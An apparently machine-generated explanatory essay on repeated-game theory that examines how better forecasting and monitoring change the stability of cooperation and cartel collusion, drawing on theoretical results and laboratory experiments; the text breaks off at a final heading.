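# How Better Prediction and Monitoring Change the Stability of Cooperation

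## How repeated dealings sustain cooperation

Many agreements have no court or police to enforce them. When two neighbours share the upkeep of a private road, or two governments agree to limit their arsenals, each side could gain by secretly doing less than it promised. Each keeps its promise because it expects that if it cheated, the other would find out and stop cooperating too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on the choices of others, can show when that expectation is strong enough to sustain cooperation.

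A better predictive model could make such an agreement either safer or easier to break, depending largely on what the model predicts and who has it. A party that can predict what honest behaviour looks like will notice sooner when the other side departs from it. But that party may also foresee when it would gain most by breaking the agreement.

Forecasting software is now good enough for this to matter in practice. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in a July 2026 post, *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments. That comparison extrapolates from human forecasts last collected in 2024. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the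 ten best AI bots. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20 in the second quarter of 2025, and chance could easily produce a gap as small as 0.26. ForecastBench draws its questions from public data series and prediction markets, so a good score is only indirect evidence that a system can predict one particular partner.

### A single round

The standard model of the temptation to break an agreement is the prisoner's dilemma. Two parties choose at the same time whether to cooperate or to defect, meaning to break the arrangement for a gain now. In the version used here the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, with party A's payoff first in each cell:

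| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Game theorists write T for the payoff of a lone defector (5), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (3), P for the payoff of mutual defection (1) and S for the payoff of a lone cooperator (0). The temptation is a party's immediate gain from defecting while the other cooperates, which is T − R, or 2 here.

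If B cooperates, A gets 3 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. A gets more by defecting in both cases, so A does not need to guess what B will do. The same is true for B, so both defect and get 1 each, although each would have got 3 if both had cooperated.

Letting one party move first does not make the two cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) traces this point to David Hume, who described two farmers who have no fondness for each other and whose corn ripens on different days. The farmer who would have to help first expects no help in return once his neighbour's harvest is in, so he doesn't help, and both lose their crops.

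In early 1950, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row to test John Nash's notion of equilibrium. The players did not defect in every round. In written comments on the experiment, Nash pointed out that a long series of rounds is a different game from a single round. If the series has no fixed end, two players who cooperate until one of them defects, and then defect for good, are in equilibrium because neither can gain by changing strategy alone.

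### The repeated game

When the two parties play repeatedly without knowing which round will be the last, what a party does now can affect what it gets later. How much those later payoffs count now depends on the discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the present value of one unit of payoff in the next round. It combines the party's patience with the chance that there will be a next round. If a party values next year's income at 90% of this year's and sees an 80% chance that the relationship will last another year, its δ is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

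The strategy Nash described, now called grim trigger, is to cooperate until someone defects and then defect forever. Suppose B follows it and A sees only two options worth comparing.

If A cooperates throughout, it gets 3 in every round. The value of that stream today is

3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If A defects now, it gets 5 once. From the next round on B defects, A's best reply is to defect as well, and both get 1 per round. The value of this is

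5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperation is at least as good for A when

3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, or 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ. Hence

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 1/2.

At δ = 0.6, for example, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting 6.5. At δ = 0.4, cooperating is worth 5 and defecting about 5.7, so A should defect.

A would not gain by waiting to defect in a later round, because A faces the same comparison in every round until someone defects. The threat is also credible. Once both sides are defecting, a party that went back to cooperating alone would get 0 instead of 1, so neither has a reason to stop defecting. Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, showed more generally that if the parties are patient enough, the threat of returning permanently to an equilibrium of the single round can sustain an outcome that every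 party prefers to that equilibrium.

### The incentive constraint

The same calculation works for any payoffs. Cooperation under grim trigger is an equilibrium if, for each party,

T − R ≤ [δ/(1 − δ)] × (R − P).

The left side is the temptation, and the right side is the expected future loss from being punished, which is the difference between the payoffs from cooperation and mutual defection, R − P, in every round from the next one on, discounted to today. The incentive constraint is that the temptation must be no larger than this loss. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the temptation and the loss per round are both 2, so the constraint holds exactly when δ/(1 − δ) is at least 1, which again means that δ must be at least 1/2.

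Few real partners would end all cooperation over one lapse, but grim trigger is useful in theory. B cannot hold A below 1 per round, so no punishment in this game is harsher, and if grim trigger cannot keep both sides cooperating in every round, no other strategy can. Gentler strategies punish defection less, so they sustain cooperation only if players give future payoffs more weight. Tit for tat, which won the computer tournaments that the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran around 1980, cooperates at first and then copies the other side's previous move. Against it, A can defect once, then cooperate while B retaliates for one round, after which both cooperate again. A gets 5 and then 0 in those two rounds, instead of 3 and 3. Steady cooperation is at least as good for A only if 3 + 3δ ≥ 5, so tit for tat needs a δ of at least 2/3.

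### Possible is not the same as likely

A cooperative equilibrium is never the only equilibrium. If B defects in every round whatever happens, A's best response is to do the same, so constant mutual defection is an equilibrium at any value of δ. Many outcomes between full cooperation and constant defection can also be equilibria. With the payoffs above, the two parties could take turns, one defecting while the other cooperates, for an average of 2.5 each per round. If the alternative is permanent mutual defection, the party whose turn it is to get 0 will still cooperate when δ is at least 1/4.

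Game theorists call the general result the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986) proved a strong form of it in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*. In a two-party game, any feasible combination of payoffs can be an equilibrium outcome if each side gets more than the other could hold it down to and both are patient enough. With more than two parties, the result needs a further technical condition. The theorem gives no reason to expect one of these equilibria over another. Calling cooperation "stable" therefore means only that it can be an equilibrium, not that it will occur.

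Experiments support both halves of that claim. In *Cooperation under the shadow of the future* (Dal Bó, 2002), pairs of anonymous subjects played for money, and a die roll after each round decided whether they would continue. Two versions of the game differed only in the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, which were 65 and 35 points in the first and 75 and 45 in the second. In both, a lone defector got 100 points and a lone cooperator got 10. By the formula above, steady cooperation requires a δ of at least about 0.54 in the first version and 0.45 in the second. The chance of another round was one half, so only the second version met the requirement. Both players cooperated in almost 19% of outcomes in the second version, compared with less than 3% in the first. Even in the second version, at least one player defected in more than four-fifths of outcomes.

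More practice raises cooperation but does not make it universal. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 subjects. In the first round of their fifteenth repeated game, 53% of subjects cooperated where cooperation could be an equilibrium, compared with 17% where it could not.

Part of the shortfall comes from doubt about what the other player will do. The threshold of 1/2 applies when A is sure that B is playing grim trigger. If A thinks B is equally likely to play grim trigger or to defect in every round, A risks getting 0 in the opening round and does better by cooperating only if δ is at least 0.6. Dal Bó and Fréchette found that subjects cooperated in the opening round 63% of the time when the game met this stricter condition and 20% of the time when it did not. *Statistical physics of human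 cooperation* (Perc, Jordan and colleagues, 2017) plots the results of such experiments against the corresponding threshold for tit for tat, which is also 0.6 for these payoffs. Subjects cooperate in the opening round more often the further the chance of another round is above that threshold.

### What a predictive model can change

The simple repeated game makes assumptions that favor cooperation. Each party sees exactly what the other has done, the temptation to defect is the same in every round, and nobody knows when the last round will come. Each side also expects the other to cooperate, and both gain equally. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, stresses that how much people can cooperate depends on the information they have as well as the rewards and punishments available to them. A predictive model changes that information, and its effect on cooperation depends on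 which of these assumptions it alters.

Monitoring gives each party signals about what the others have already done. It is perfect if each party sees the others' actions exactly, public if all of them see the same signal, and private if they see different signals. A forecast is a signal about something still to come, which a party receives before it acts. Monitoring affects what a party expects to happen after it defects, while a forecast affects what it knows when it decides whether to defect. The same software can supply both. For example, a café owner who uses software to predict sales can also estimate how much flour the kitchen should have used.

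That estimate is used for monitoring when the owner compares it with the flour left in the store and notices that the miller has been delivering short sacks. In the constraint, information about past actions changes the probability that a defection is punished. A miller who expects the owner to notice has a much larger expected future loss to weigh against the temptation to cheat than one who expects to get away with it.

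Forecasts of coming temptations affect the other side of the inequality, T − R. For example, a plumber has promised regular customers quick help at the usual rate. When the weather forecast shows a week of hard frost, in which strangers with burst pipes will pay three times as much, the plumber knows in advance that the promise will cost the most to keep that week.

News about when a relationship will end changes δ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the prospect of meeting again is a common explanation for why people are more courteous in a village than in a big city and tip better in restaurants near home. Someone who learns that the family next door has sold their house has less reason to keep lending them tools, and if the moving date is known, δ falls to zero on the last day.

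A prediction of the other party's next choice can change which payoffs are compared, because R and T both assume that the partner cooperates. Suppose that two colleagues take turns driving to work, and one of them can tell from the other's habits that he will not turn up on Friday. Her choice for that day is then between 0 and 1 rather than between 3 and 5. If she can instead predict how he would react to her defecting, say by sulking for a day and then forgiving her, the prediction changes her expected future loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls people whose intentions others can partly read "translucent", and suggests that firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals because they may have to deliberate in public.

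Forecasts of who will gain from an agreement change R − P differently for each party. Two farmers agree to share the cost of a drainage ditch, each thinking his own land is as likely to flood as his neighbour's. A new flood map then shows that nearly all the water will collect on one side of the boundary. The farmer on that side now has more to lose if cooperation breaks down. The other now gains little from cooperating, so the right-hand side of his constraint shrinks towards zero. The agreement needs both constraints to hold, so it can fail despite a large total gain if almost all of that gain goes to one farmer.

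## Detecting defection more accurately and sooner

In the simple repeated game, B sees every defection before the next round begins. Real partners miss some defections and learn of others late. Suppose B notices a defection only with probability q. B also cannot infer A's move from its own payoff, because luck affects that payoff too. The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are therefore now averages. B still plays grim trigger, but can respond only to defections it notices.

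A's temptation is 2, as before. The loss of 2 per round from the next round on now follows only with probability q, so the incentive constraint becomes

2 ≤ q × [δ/(1 − δ)] × 2.

Dividing by 2 and multiplying by 1 − δ gives 1 − δ ≤ qδ, and hence

δ ≥ 1/(1 + q).

If B notices every defection, deterrence requires a δ of at least 0.50. If B notices half of them, the threshold rises to 0.67, and if B notices one in ten, to 0.91. The threshold is the same if A plans to keep defecting until B notices, because A faces the same choice again after each defection that B misses. Patient parties can sustain cooperation even with poor monitoring. At δ = 0.9, B needs to notice only one defection in nine.

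Monitoring can also be accurate but slow. If the detection lag is k rounds, A can collect 5 in each of k rounds before B responds, after which both get 1. As a discounted average per round, defecting is worth 5(1 − δᵏ) + δᵏ and steady cooperation is worth 3, so cooperation is at least as good when δᵏ ≥ 1/2. The threshold for δ is the usual 0.50 with a lag of one round and 0.79 with a lag of three. It rises to 0.94 with a lag of twelve, as when partners deal every month but learn of each other's conduct a year late.

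### False alarms

Monitoring that catches more defections often raises more false alarms too. Let f be the probability that an alarm sounds in a given round when both parties cooperated, and q the probability that it sounds when one of them defected. Both parties hear the alarm, and neither can tell whether it is false. Under grim trigger, the first false alarm ends cooperation for good.

While cooperation lasts, each party gets 2 more per round than under mutual defection, and cooperation survives each round with probability 1 − f. The discounted average payoff per round is therefore

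1 + 2(1 − δ)/(1 − δ + δf).

At δ = 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 5% gives each party about 2.38 out of a possible 3. Cutting the rate to 1% raises this to about 2.83.

False alarms weaken deterrence as well. With both kinds of error, the threshold becomes δ ≥ 1/(1 + q − 2f). The false-alarm rate f counts twice because a party that cooperates may be punished anyway, and because a defector has less to lose when false alarms would have ended cooperation sooner. At δ = 0.9, q must be at least 21% if f is 5%, compared with 13% if f is 1%.

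Parties can limit the damage from false alarms by being lenient. At δ = 0.9, an alarm that catches half of all defections and has a false-alarm rate of 5% deters defection more strongly than necessary, so the parties could let a shared lottery decide whether an alarm counts. If about 28% of alarms count, the threat is still just strong enough to deter defection, and the average payoff rises from 2.38 to 2.78. For sufficiently patient parties, the best average payoff that any rule of this kind achieves is 3 − 2f/(q − f). This limit does not depend on δ, so only a higher ratio of true to false alarms can raise it.

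Edward Green and Robert Porter built a model of cartels on the same logic in 1984. As Aoyagi and Fréchette (2009) explain in *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy*, the firms in it see the market price but not each other's output. A low price may mean that a firm has secretly produced too much or that demand was weak. The firms hold output down as long as the price stays above a threshold. When the price falls below the threshold, they return to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods. In equilibrium nobody cheats, so every price war follows a fall in demand. The firms could all work this out, but they still have to carry out the price war, because cheating would be profitable if low prices had no consequences.

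Economists have tested the model on the Joint Executive Committee, an American railroad cartel of the 1880s. According to Aoyagi and Fréchette's review, Glenn Ellison found in 1994 that the cartel kept prices much closer to the monopoly level than earlier estimates had suggested. He also found evidence of secret price cutting, which the model does not predict, and estimated that the punishments were too weak to deter it.

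### How much information cooperation needs

Michihiro Kandori proved in 1992 that better public monitoring never removes an equilibrium payoff when δ is fixed. Monitoring is better if its signal is more informative, meaning that adding noise to that signal can reproduce the other one. The theorem, which Kim and Obara (2025) restate in *Asymptotic Value of Monitoring Structures in Stochastic Games*, applies to perfect public equilibria, in which each party's strategy depends only on signals that everyone sees and no party could gain by changing its strategy after any history of those signals.

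The proof shows that the parties can use the more accurate alarm to imitate the old one. Suppose the false-alarm rate falls from 5% to 1% while the alarm still catches half of all defections. The parties can recreate the old alarm by ignoring about 4% of the new alarms at random and acting in about 4% of silent rounds as if an alarm had sounded. They can therefore still sustain anything they could sustain before. They may also be able to do better, though the theorem does not imply that they will.

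Kandori's theorem ranks signals but does not give the amount of information that cooperation requires. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023), in *Monitoring versus Discounting in Repeated Games*, derived a limit that holds in every equilibrium, whether signals are public or private:

deviation gain ≤ √[δ/(1 − δ) × detectability × payoff variance].

The deviation gain is how much a party would raise its average payoff by cheating in some way, such as defecting whenever it is supposed to cooperate, before counting any punishment. The factor δ/(1 − δ) is the weight of the future relative to the present.

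Detectability is how much the deviation changes the distribution of signals. Sugaya and Wolitzky measure it by the χ²-divergence. This is the average squared proportional change in each signal's probability from its probability under honest play, weighted by how often honest play produces that signal. For an alarm that sounds with probability q after the deviation and f under honest play, the divergence is (q − f)²/[f(1 − f)]. If q is 50%, cutting the false alarm rate f from 5% to 1% raises the divergence from about 4.3 to about 24.

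Payoff variance is how much a party's payoff varies over the relationship. It appears in the bound because rewards and punishments work only by making payoffs vary. If both parties cooperated in every round regardless of the signals, the variance would be zero and nothing would deter either from cheating. The bound therefore rules out perfect cooperation under noisy monitoring, which is consistent with the price wars in Green and Porter's model.

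Payoffs in any given game have a limited range, which caps the variance, so the limit on cooperation depends mainly on the ratio of detectability to 1 − δ. Roughly 1/(1 − δ) rounds matter to a party today, which is 10 rounds at δ = 0.9 and 100 at δ = 0.99. Detectability sets how fast evidence about the party's conduct builds up over those rounds. If detectability is small relative to 1 − δ, too little evidence builds up in that time, and each party does roughly what it would do in a single round.

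In the running example, suppose that each round produces a separate signal of what each party did, and that each signal is right 51% of the time. The detectability of a single defection is about 0.0016. With payoffs between 0 and 5, the variance is at most 6.25. If A cooperates in a share s of rounds, switching to always defecting would gain it at least s per round on average, and the detectability of that plan is 0.0016s. At δ = 0.9, the bound requires s² ≤ 9 × 0.0016s × 6.25, so A can cooperate in at most 9% of rounds. At δ = 0.99, the same calculation gives a limit of 99%.

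Sugaya and Wolitzky also proved a near-converse for public monitoring with a separate signal of each party's action. If detectability is much larger than 1 − δ and no signal is extremely rare, the parties can sustain almost any payoffs that give each of them more than a single-round equilibrium would.

A predictive model can raise detectability without a new source of data. Suppose the miller withholds 1 kg of flour from each delivery, and the café owner's estimate of the amount used is typically off by 10 kg. If the errors follow a normal distribution, detectability is about 0.01. If software that accounts for weather and holidays halves the typical error to 5 kg, detectability rises to about 0.04. This has the same effect on the bound as raising δ from 0.9 to 0.973.

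The requirement becomes harder to meet as groups grow. In *Repeated Games with Many Players*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) study groups of N members whose individual results each contain independent noise. They measure a group's information by its channel capacity, C, the most that one round's signals can reveal about all the members' results. Cooperation is impossible if C/N, the information per member, is much smaller than 1 − δ. A market price or a fishery's total catch does not become more informative as members join, so cooperation based on it requires more patient members as the group grows. Ratings like those on eBay produce a separate signal for each seller, so the information grows with the membership.

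Random audits, which make each member's result public with some fixed probability, can sustain cooperation with close to the minimum amount of information, provided that members cannot predict whom the auditor will pick. Punishing everyone when the group's result falls below a threshold works far worse. One member's defection rarely decides whether the group misses the threshold, so the threat gives each member little reason to cooperate. Group punishment works only if 1/(1 − δ) grows exponentially with the number of members. Sugaya and Wolitzky point to the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers that monitors individual sales and can fine offenders, impound their syrup and ultimately seize their farms.

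### When better or faster signals hurt

Kandori compared signals that arrive at the end of each round. Changing when they arrive can reverse his conclusion. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) separates three changes that people often treat as one: a lower interest rate, a shorter period before parties can change their actions, and a shorter lag before they see accumulated information. Under perfect monitoring, all three have the same effect. Under imperfect monitoring, a lower interest rate still helps, but faster action or faster reporting can make cooperation harder.

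In the alarm example, delaying reports can raise the average payoff. With q = 50%, f = 5% and δ = 0.99, the best average payoff is 2.78 if the parties hear about each round immediately and respond to single alarms. Suppose instead that reports arrive two at a time, after every second round, and the parties switch to permanent defection only if an alarm sounded in both rounds, and then only about half the time. This still deters defection in either round, because one defection makes a double alarm ten times as likely. But honest parties face a false double alarm only once in 400 pairs of rounds, so the average payoff rises to 2.89.

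With prompt reports, the parties could not solve the problem by agreeing to punish only after two alarms. After a first round without an alarm, A would know that an alarm in the second could not lead to punishment, and would defect. Delaying the reports helps because A does not learn whether the first round raised an alarm until it has made both choices.

Kandori's result also depends on players using strategies based only on public signals. *Less Is More* (Kandori and Obara, 2006) lets players also condition on their own past actions, which the other side cannot see. In its repeated prisoner's dilemma, the set of equilibrium payoffs grows and comes close to full efficiency as the public signal becomes less sensitive to the players' actions. More information can also hurt cooperation when the signals are private. Kim and Obara cite a cartel model in which greater transparency hinders collusion.

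A further assumption is that every round is the same game. In a stochastic game, conditions such as demand or interest rates change from round to round, and the parties' actions may affect them. The next round's conditions are then a signal of what someone did, but they also determine which punishments are available. A change in conditions might expose a defector when the others have no effective way to respond. Kim and Obara report a 2019 counterexample by Daehyun Kim, in which a more informative combination of signals and conditions does not enlarge the set of equilibrium payoffs at a fixed δ.

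Kim and Obara recovered the result for very patient players, showing that the equilibrium set expands with better information as δ approaches 1, provided that payoffs can vary enough across players. Such players can even benefit from replacing a mediocre signal in every round with a sharper but occasional one, because they lose little by waiting. At a moderate δ, the same change might destroy cooperation.

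*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) models a defender that faces attacks, such as cyberattacks, from several possible attackers. The defender sees a noisy signal of who was responsible and then decides whether to retaliate, rather than following a rule agreed in advance. It wants to retaliate only against the guilty party. In this model, fewer false alarms strengthen deterrence, but seeking too much certainty can weaken it.

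Suppose the evidence after an attack makes it 70% likely that country X was responsible, and the defender retaliates if the probability is at least 60%. A new forensic test confirms X's guilt in half of the cases where X is guilty, and is otherwise inconclusive. After an inconclusive result, the probability of guilt falls to 0.35/0.65, or 54%, and the defender holds back. If X's behaviour has not changed, a guilty X now escapes retaliation half the time when the initial evidence points to it, whereas before the test it always faced retaliation. In Kandori's setting, the parties could sustain the old equilibrium by ignoring the extra information, but a defender who decides after the attack cannot credibly promise to ignore the test.

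When one of several possible attackers becomes more aggressive, suspicion shifts towards it and away from the others, who then have less to fear and become more aggressive too. Detecting more attacks can therefore backfire if the additional ones are hard to attribute.

### What happens in the laboratory

Aoyagi and Fréchette tested the effect of noise on 240 subjects at Ohio State University. Pairs played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round. After each round, both players saw the same number, the public signal. Without noise, it would be 20 if both had cooperated, 18 if one had defected and 16 if both had defected. Different groups played with different amounts of noise. The table scales payoffs so that 0 is constant mutual defection and 1 is constant mutual cooperation. The theoretical maximum applies to symmetric strategies based on the public signal.

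| Standard deviation of the noise | Theoretical maximum | Average payoff in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.845 |
| 1.4 | 0.948 | 0.774 |
| 5.7 | 0.486 | 0.695 |
| 14.1 | 0 | 0.467 |
| No signal | 0 | 0.270 |

Each reduction in noise raised payoffs, as the theory predicts, but the effect was much smaller than predicted. Reducing the standard deviation of the noise from 14.1 to 1.4 raised payoffs by 0.31, compared with a predicted increase of up to 0.95. By the last game, 85% of subjects cooperated in the opening round where theory allows cooperation, compared with 41% where it does not. Some of that cooperation did not depend on monitoring, since subjects who met a new partner every round still had an average payoff of 0.418.

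A later experiment found no such steady benefit from accuracy. In *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games*, Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette (2019) kept the expected payoffs fixed and varied only what players saw. Monitoring was perfect in one version, public in another and private in the third. In the public and private versions, the signal of each choice was wrong 10% of the time. The chance of another round was again 90%.

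In theory, private monitoring makes cooperation much harder. If A is sure that B cooperates, A should treat a bad signal as noise, since punishing B would only provoke retaliation. But if A never responds to bad signals, B can cheat freely. Only complicated strategies with some randomness can solve this problem.

The 2015 working paper by Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette reports that 206 subjects at New York University cooperated at least as often when monitoring was noisy. Over the last four games, cooperation rates were 46% under perfect monitoring, 58% under noisy public monitoring and 46% under noisy private monitoring. The difference between perfect and public monitoring was statistically significant, so removing the noise went with less cooperation in that comparison. Players facing noise were more lenient, which made sense because grim trigger, which never forgives an apparent defection,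 would preserve only 37% of the gain from cooperating when two signals are each wrong 10% of the time.

Better evidence can also make people less forgiving. *Sustaining Cooperation with Correlated Information* (Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler, 2024) analysed the choices of 136 subjects at the University of Konstanz, who could chat for two minutes before each game. The chance of another round (δ) was 0.8, and signals were wrong 20% of the time. In one version, the two public signals always matched if both players had made the same choice, so a mismatch proved that one of them had defected. Cooperation then required a δ of 0.54. In the other version, the signals were independent and cooperation required a δ of 0.81, just above the actual value.

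Average cooperation was nearly the same with the more revealing signals (78%) as with the independent ones (79%). With the revealing signals, many subjects understood what a mismatch meant, and about 40% played a strategy of defecting forever after the first one. With the independent signals, an estimated 76% simply kept cooperating. Among subjects who had cooperated and then received a bad signal about their partner but a good one about themselves, 33% cooperated again with the revealing signals and 79% with the independent ones. Over the first five rounds of the last three games, cooperation fell by 19 percentage points with the revealing signals and by 9 with the independent ones.

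*Frequency of Interaction, Communication and Collusion* by Bigoni, Potters and Spagnolo (2019) is the most direct test of how the speed of reaction affects cooperation. Two sellers each chose to offer three or four units and saw only a noisy market price. They could change their quantities every period, every second period or every third. When players see each other's actions perfectly, faster reactions support cooperation, even in games with a known end. With a noisy price, theory predicted that collusion could last only at the middle speed. Sellers who could react every period would start too many price wars over random price dips, and sellers who had to wait three periods would find cheating too profitable.

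Without communication, the sellers cooperated about 25% of the time at every speed. When they could chat before each game, they cooperated about 70% of the time, and speed made a difference. Initial cooperation lasted an average of 5.9 periods at the middle speed, 2.9 at the fastest and 3.1 at the slowest. Games at the middle speed also happened to run longer. After Bigoni and colleagues adjusted for this, the average cooperation rate was significantly higher at the middle speed than at either of the others, but the difference in the length of initial cooperation between the middle and fastest speeds was no longer significant. The sellers seem to have understood the danger of reacting too fast, since they discussed being lenient about low prices in 18.5% of chats at the fastest speed and 4.8% at the slowest.

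## Forecasting when defection pays most

In most real arrangements, the gain from defecting changes over time. For example, a cartel member gains more by undercutting the others in a month when many customers are buying. Members can use demand forecasts to predict when that will be.

### Why cartels cut prices in booms

Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, added this variation to the repeated game. N firms make the same product at the same constant unit cost. Demand changes at random from period to period, and every firm sees the current demand before setting its price. A firm that charges slightly less than the others takes the whole market for that period. After that, all the firms compete the price down to cost and earn no profit.

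Call the price that maximizes the firms' joint profit the full price. A firm that undercuts it earns almost N times its usual share, so its temptation is N − 1 times that share and grows with demand. The expected future loss, K, stays the same in every period, because current demand says nothing about later demand. The incentive constraint,

(N − 1) × (profit per firm) ≤ K,

therefore fails in the periods of highest demand, if it fails at all.

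The cartel can survive a boom because the firms know that nobody would keep to the full price, so they agree on a lower one that gives each of them exactly K/(N − 1). Above the cutoff, the price has to fall further as demand rises, since the same profit comes from a larger market. No firm cheats or is punished. In Green and Porter's model, by contrast, price wars follow weak demand.

Other agreements can use the same remedy. If the plumber's regular customers agree in advance to pay a surcharge in weeks of hard frost, the plumber has less to gain by deserting them.

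The result is strongest when firms compete on price and their unit costs are constant. If costs rise steeply with output, a firm that cheats would not want to serve the whole market. In one of Rotemberg and Saloner's numerical examples, with five firms and a δ of 0.7, the price falls as demand passes the cutoff but starts to rise again at the highest levels of demand. If firms choose quantities instead of prices, higher demand sometimes reduces the temptation to cheat.

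Demand in real markets also tends to persist, so current demand helps predict future demand. According to the review in *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (Ye, 2025), Kandori showed in 1991 that price cuts can still occur during booms when demand is persistent. Haltiwanger and Harrington found in the same year that, at a given level of demand, a cartel's prices are lower when demand is falling than when it is rising, because a firm that expects a slump has less future profit to lose by undercutting the cartel.

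The historical evidence for price wars in booms is suggestive. In the working-paper version, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), Rotemberg and Saloner challenged the common view that cartels break down in recessions. They found that from 1947 to 1981 the price of American cement, relative to other prices, tended to fall when the economy grew faster. They also cited Timothy Bresnahan's study of the car industry, in which a competitive model fitted the boom year of 1955 and a collusive one fitted 1954 and 1956.

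Their third case is the railroad cartel of the 1880s, which economists have also used to test Green and Porter's model. The three years with the worst price wars, 1881, 1884 and 1885, were also the three in which the railroads carried the most grain from Chicago to New York. Low rates could have drawn that grain away from the lake boats. But the cartel did not control when the Straits of Mackinac were open to shipping, and the straits were closed longest between April and December in 1881 and 1885.

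Broader data give the theory weaker support. *Business Cycles and Oligopoly Supergames*, which covers a range of American manufacturing industries, finds little sign of price wars in either booms or recessions. But it also finds that prices in high-margin industries tend to move against the business cycle, as Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts.

### How precise a forecast the sellers can tolerate

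In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms know current demand exactly. To see what happens as knowledge improves, suppose two sellers share a market. Good and bad periods are equally likely, and at the full price the sellers' joint profit is 3 in a good period and 1 in a bad one. Only the number of customers varies, so the full price is always the same.

Before setting prices, both sellers receive the same forecast, "high" or "low", which is right with probability ρ. After a "high" forecast, the expected joint profit is

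m = 3ρ + 1 × (1 − ρ) = 1 + 2ρ.

A seller that keeps to the full price expects m/2, and one that undercuts expects m, so the temptation is m/2. The average joint profit over all periods is 2, so a seller that defects loses 1 per period from the next period on. The full price holds after a "high" forecast only if

m/2 ≤ δ/(1 − δ), or δ ≥ m/(m + 2).

| Forecast precision (ρ) | Expected joint profit after "high" (m) | δ needed for the full price | Best average profit per seller at δ = 0.55 |
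|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2.0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 0.56 | 0.96 |
| 0.90 | 2.8 | 0.58 | 0.77 |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 0.60 | 0.64 |

Once ρ passes about 0.72, a pair with a δ of 0.55 can no longer sustain the full price after a "high" forecast and must charge less. If the future loss stayed at 1 per period, perfect forecasts would force the sellers to cut their joint profit in good periods only from 3 to 2.44. But lower profits in good periods also leave each seller with less to lose by defecting, so they must cut further. Their joint profit in good periods ends up at 1.57, about half the original amount.

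Sellers with a δ of at least 0.6 can hold the full price even when they know that demand is high, so the forecast does not harm them. Sellers with a δ below 0.5 cannot collude with or without the forecast.

### When forecasting helps the cartel more than it hurts

Sellers in this example have no good use for a forecast, because the full price never changes. Real sellers buy forecasting software to fit their prices to demand. *Collusion by Algorithm* (Miklós-Thal and Tucker, 2019) models both effects together. In the model, sellers compete on price in a repeated game with random demand. Each period, they receive data that help predict demand, and they can base their prices on the forecast and past prices.

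In *AI, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2024), Miklós-Thal and Tucker explain that better forecasts let colluding sellers charge more when demand is high and less when it is low, which raises their profits. Better forecasts also make undercutting more tempting when sellers expect high demand. Very patient sellers can resist undercutting, so they keep the higher profits. If sellers are only moderately patient, forecasts that are too accurate make the full price unsustainable when predicted demand is high, so they have to charge less in those periods.

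A market that Ye later used for simulations shows the size of both effects. At a price of p, customers buy 10 − p units in a good period and 6 − p in a bad one, and production costs nothing. The full price is 5 in a good period, for a joint profit of 25, and 3 in a bad one, for a joint profit of 9. Sellers without a forecast would charge 4 in every period and earn an average joint profit of 16. With perfect forecasts and enough patience, they would earn 17. The table gives the highest average joint profit that two sellers can sustain.

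| Forecast precision (ρ) | δ = 0.60 | δ = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| 0.75 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| 0.90 | 16.6 | 13.2 |
| 1.00 | 17.0 | 11.6 |

At a δ of 0.55, joint profit rises slightly as forecasts improve, reaching about 16.2 at a precision of 0.73. The constraint then starts to bind, and profit falls steeply. For any δ between 0.50 and about 0.59, sellers earn less with perfect forecasts than with none, because the added temptation to defect outweighs the gain from better prices. That range is narrow, but sellers within it can lose much more than patient sellers gain. At a δ of 0.50, perfect forecasts cut joint profit from 16 to 9.

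Better forecasts can also help or hurt customers. Consumer surplus, which is what purchases are worth to buyers beyond the price, averages 10 in this market if the sellers collude without a forecast. Perfect forecasts lower it to 8.5 if the sellers' δ is 0.60, but raise it to about 19 if δ is 0.55, because the price then drops to 3 in bad periods and 1.7 in good ones. Miklós-Thal and Tucker conclude that better forecasting can lower prices, despite regulators' fears that algorithms will help sellers collude.

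These results assume that each seller sees the other's past prices and that both receive the whole forecast. Martin and Rasch (2022) find that when prices are hidden, profits first fall and then rise as prediction improves, and a software supplier might protect a cartel by withholding some forecasts of high demand.

### Information about the past and about the future

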